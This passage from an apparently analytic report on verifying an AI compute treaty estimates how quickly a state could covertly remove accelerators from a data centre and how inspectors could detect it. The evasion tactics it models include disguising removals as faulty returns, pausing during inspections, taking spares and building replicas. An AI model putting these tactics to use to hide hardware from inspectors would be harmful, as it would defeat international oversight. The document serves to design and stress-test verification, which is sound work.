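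The state doesn't have to account for any truck in the first window, but in the second, inspectors can compare the state's own log with the camera's count. In both windows, the state could show good faith by letting inspectors fly over the site when they ask (paragraph 40), but it has no duty to agree.

Gate checks are the most reliable of these measures, but a state that knows the timetable will avoid them. They mainly trap whatever is still inside. At the slow rate of ten racks a day, the state would have removed 20 racks by the time the inspectors arrived, and the other 119 would have to go through a search or stay for the count.

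Declared sites are much better protected. Inspectors reach the perimeter up to 36 hours after notice, when 34 of the 139 racks would still be inside, and enter the halls about three hours later (calculation). By then, if the treaty uses chip replies, up to 7,560 accelerators would have stopped replying, compared with about a hundred that leave for repair in a normal week. Inspectors would also have a baseline inventory, and by the sampling rule, checking 30 racks or 30 servers chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing or false when 10% are gone (calculation). The state is unlikely to get this much out of a declared site unnoticed unless it can falsify both the count and the chip replies.

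### Single modules over six months

A state could instead remove the same 10,000 accelerators over six months, or about 55 a day. Each day's accelerators would weigh about 140 kg when packed (calculation). In the newest racks, the natural unit to remove is a tray of four accelerators, which weighs 29 kg according to Lenovo's guide to its GB300 rack.

Gate checks add little here because inspectors are absent from the gate for most of the six months. On the Convention's timetable, a challenge inspection puts them there for at most six and a half days, during which about 360 accelerators, or four car loads, would leave. Private cars are exempt from search, so gate checks would have no chance of detecting these loads. If inspectors could search one car in five, and each search had a 50% chance of finding the accelerators, the chance of detecting at least one load would be 34% (calculation), but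 the state could pause removals until the inspectors had gone.

Resident inspectors would do better against unrecorded loads, but much worse against modules that left as faulty returns, because the contents of each crate would match its label. At a failure rate of 5% a year, the removal would raise weekly returns from about 98 to about 480 (calculation), and the increase would show in the totals and in the manufacturer's records. Inspectors could also check for replacements. A genuine return normally brings one back, so 10,000 returns without replacements would leave the site's stock 10% smaller.

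If the state doesn't record the departures, detection depends on the baseline inventory and the recount. After three months, about 5,000 accelerators would be missing. If technicians had emptied 625 servers, inspectors opening a quarterly sample of 74 would have a 98% chance of finding at least one of them. If technicians had instead taken one module from each of 5,000 servers, inspectors would need to open only six for a 95% chance of finding a missing module (calculation). Without a baseline, inspectors who found empty slots couldn't tell whether those slots had ever been full.

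However, a quarterly recount may come too late. The first 1,000 accelerators would have left after 18 days and could pass the draft treaty's limit about ten days later, two months before the recount (calculation). Chip replies could reveal the removals sooner, because 55 accelerators would stop replying each day and need a repair ticket. Taking boxed spares first would not set off an alarm unless inspectors had already sealed them. Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays on site equal to 2% of the order, which at the example site would be 500 trays holding 2,000 accelerators (calculation).

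### False alarms in an ordinary week

Each measure also sometimes flags honest operators. The table gives estimates of how often this would happen at the example site, based on the traffic, failure and error rates given earlier. Most of those rates are assumptions or come from other sites.

| Measure | Lawful events flagged in a week (calculation) | Who can settle them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that don't reply | 560 to 670 | Operator, with repair tickets |
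| Drops in a hall's power use | about 54 for one run like Llama 3's | Operator, with job records |
| Gate search, returns sent out daily | up to 7 | Manufacturer, with return records |
| Cargo scan that wrongly flags 5% of trucks | 3 or 4 | Inspectors, by opening the truck |
| Accidental breaks in seals on 3,125 racks | fewer than 1 | Inspectors, by opening the rack |
| Road camera, 16 or more trucks a day | about 1 every 3 weeks | Operator, with gate records |
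| Errors found by a quarterly sample of 74 servers | about 1 every 8 months | Operator, by finding the server or its papers |

Silent chips and power drops produce nearly all the alarms, but software can match them to tickets and job records. People would have to handle four or five alarms a week if the site sent its returns in one declared crate, and 11 or 12 if it sent them daily. Even the lower figure is over 200 a year, almost all of which would be false. Inspectors who came to expect false alarms might stop looking carefully.

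Register errors may be more common than the 0.5% assumed here. SK tes warns that asset lists stop matching what is physically on site over time. In its *Major Hyperscale Decommissioning Project*, which involved over 72,000 storage drives, staff checked mismatches by hand and asked the site about drives that were not on the list. The company does not say how many mismatches it found. This is a contractor's account of its own work, but the company has no obvious reason to make up errors in the records.

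Part X of the Convention leaves the inspected state to explain whatever inspectors could not fully examine, but it sets no standard for a sufficient explanation and no deadline before the end of the inspection. An AI treaty could let on-site inspectors close any alarm they have resolved by looking, give the operator two days to explain the rest, and send only the unexplained ones to the treaty body. Governments would then see a handful of cases a year. The operator would have a strong incentive to keep good records, because working from poor ones would use up its two days.

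### Which assumptions change the result

The speed of removal and the inspectors' arrival time determine how much leaves before anyone checks a truck. The table gives calculated figures for how many accelerators a state that wants to move 10,000 would have removed by the time inspectors reach the gate.

| Racks removed a day | Inspectors arrive after 12 hours | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
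| 10 | 360 | 720 | 1,440 |
| 70 | 2,520 | 5,040 | 10,000 |
| 230 | 8,280 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Earlier arrival helps a lot at the middle rate but hardly matters at the highest, because most of the hardware would be gone within 12 hours. Even the smallest number in the table is over 700 H100-equivalents, more than 40 times the draft treaty's limit, so inspectors could not realistically arrive early enough to enforce that limit at an undeclared site. A freeze on outbound hardware would not slow the trucks, but it would make each truckload a violation if inspectors later learned what was on board.

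The quality of truck searches matters much less, as long as inspectors search every truck. The next table shows the effect of changing other assumptions about a 10% removal completed before the inspectors arrive.

| Situation | Chance that inspectors notice (calculation) |
|---|---|
| Undeclared site, no traffic count | Close to zero, apart from traces in the building |
| Undeclared site, road camera, hardware leaves as racks | 78% |
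| The same, but the state postpones half its ordinary freight | 18% |
| Declared site, 30 servers checked, every replica recognised | 95% |
| Declared site, 296 servers checked, one replica in ten recognised | 95% |
| Declared site, replicas that no check recognises | Zero from the count |

The baseline inventory makes the largest difference. With one, even poor checks are useful if inspectors do enough of them. The last row describes a state that has prepared for years and built over a thousand convincing replicas. Against such a state, running a test program on the servers matters more than any measure at the gate.

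The road camera is the cheapest way to improve the odds of detecting a removal at an undeclared site, but only if it is in place before the inspection and the inspected state doesn't control it.

### Traces that stay in the building

Erasing the traces of a removal takes longer than moving the hardware. When workers dismantled Titan, they disconnected the electrical supply, locked the cooling pipes shut and cut the bundles of fibre-optic and network cable under the floor. In Sacramento, moving a rack meant lifting floor panels and disconnecting power cables and the rods that secured the rack against earthquakes. Inspectors who find capped pipes, cut cables and unused power feeds can estimate how many racks stood there. If 139 positions at the example site were connected but empty, there would at least be unexplained space for 10,000 accelerators (calculation).

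If an operator says that the racks have not arrived yet, inspectors can check the cooling connections to help test the claim. A GB300 rack takes coolant through manifolds at the rear, and Lenovo's *Install compute tray* tells technicians to pump coolant into a tray until no air bubbles remain. Pipes that have carried coolant will probably contain some residue unless someone has flushed them, whereas pipes awaiting their first rack may still be dry if the operator has not filled them early for testing.

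Power records are harder to explain away, because the electricity company may hold a copy. Removing 10% of the hardware would cut the example site's peak demand by about 22 megawatts including cooling, over four times the swing that weather might cause (calculation). If demand fell in the week of the notice and stayed down, the operator could claim that the racks were idle, but not that they had never been there. Restarting the racks would test that claim. Meters on each rack would show which positions were empty, since a full GB300 rack draws about 135 kilowatts.

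Software and services can also show that machines are gone. Twitter's code contained about 70,000 references to the Sacramento site, and the service failed repeatedly in the months after the servers were removed. A cluster used only for training has no public users to notice an outage, but its job schedules and network configuration would list the missing machines, and its staff would know when the machines stopped.

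A hurried removal also involves many witnesses. Musk's team hired local movers, paid them in cash and offered a dollar for each extra rack, and other companies' staff at the site watched them work. The two-day scenario needs at least 50 people to disconnect the hardware and drivers for up to 21 trucks. A state could use soldiers and threaten anyone who talked, but it could not stop someone from leaving the country a year later and describing the removal to inspectors.
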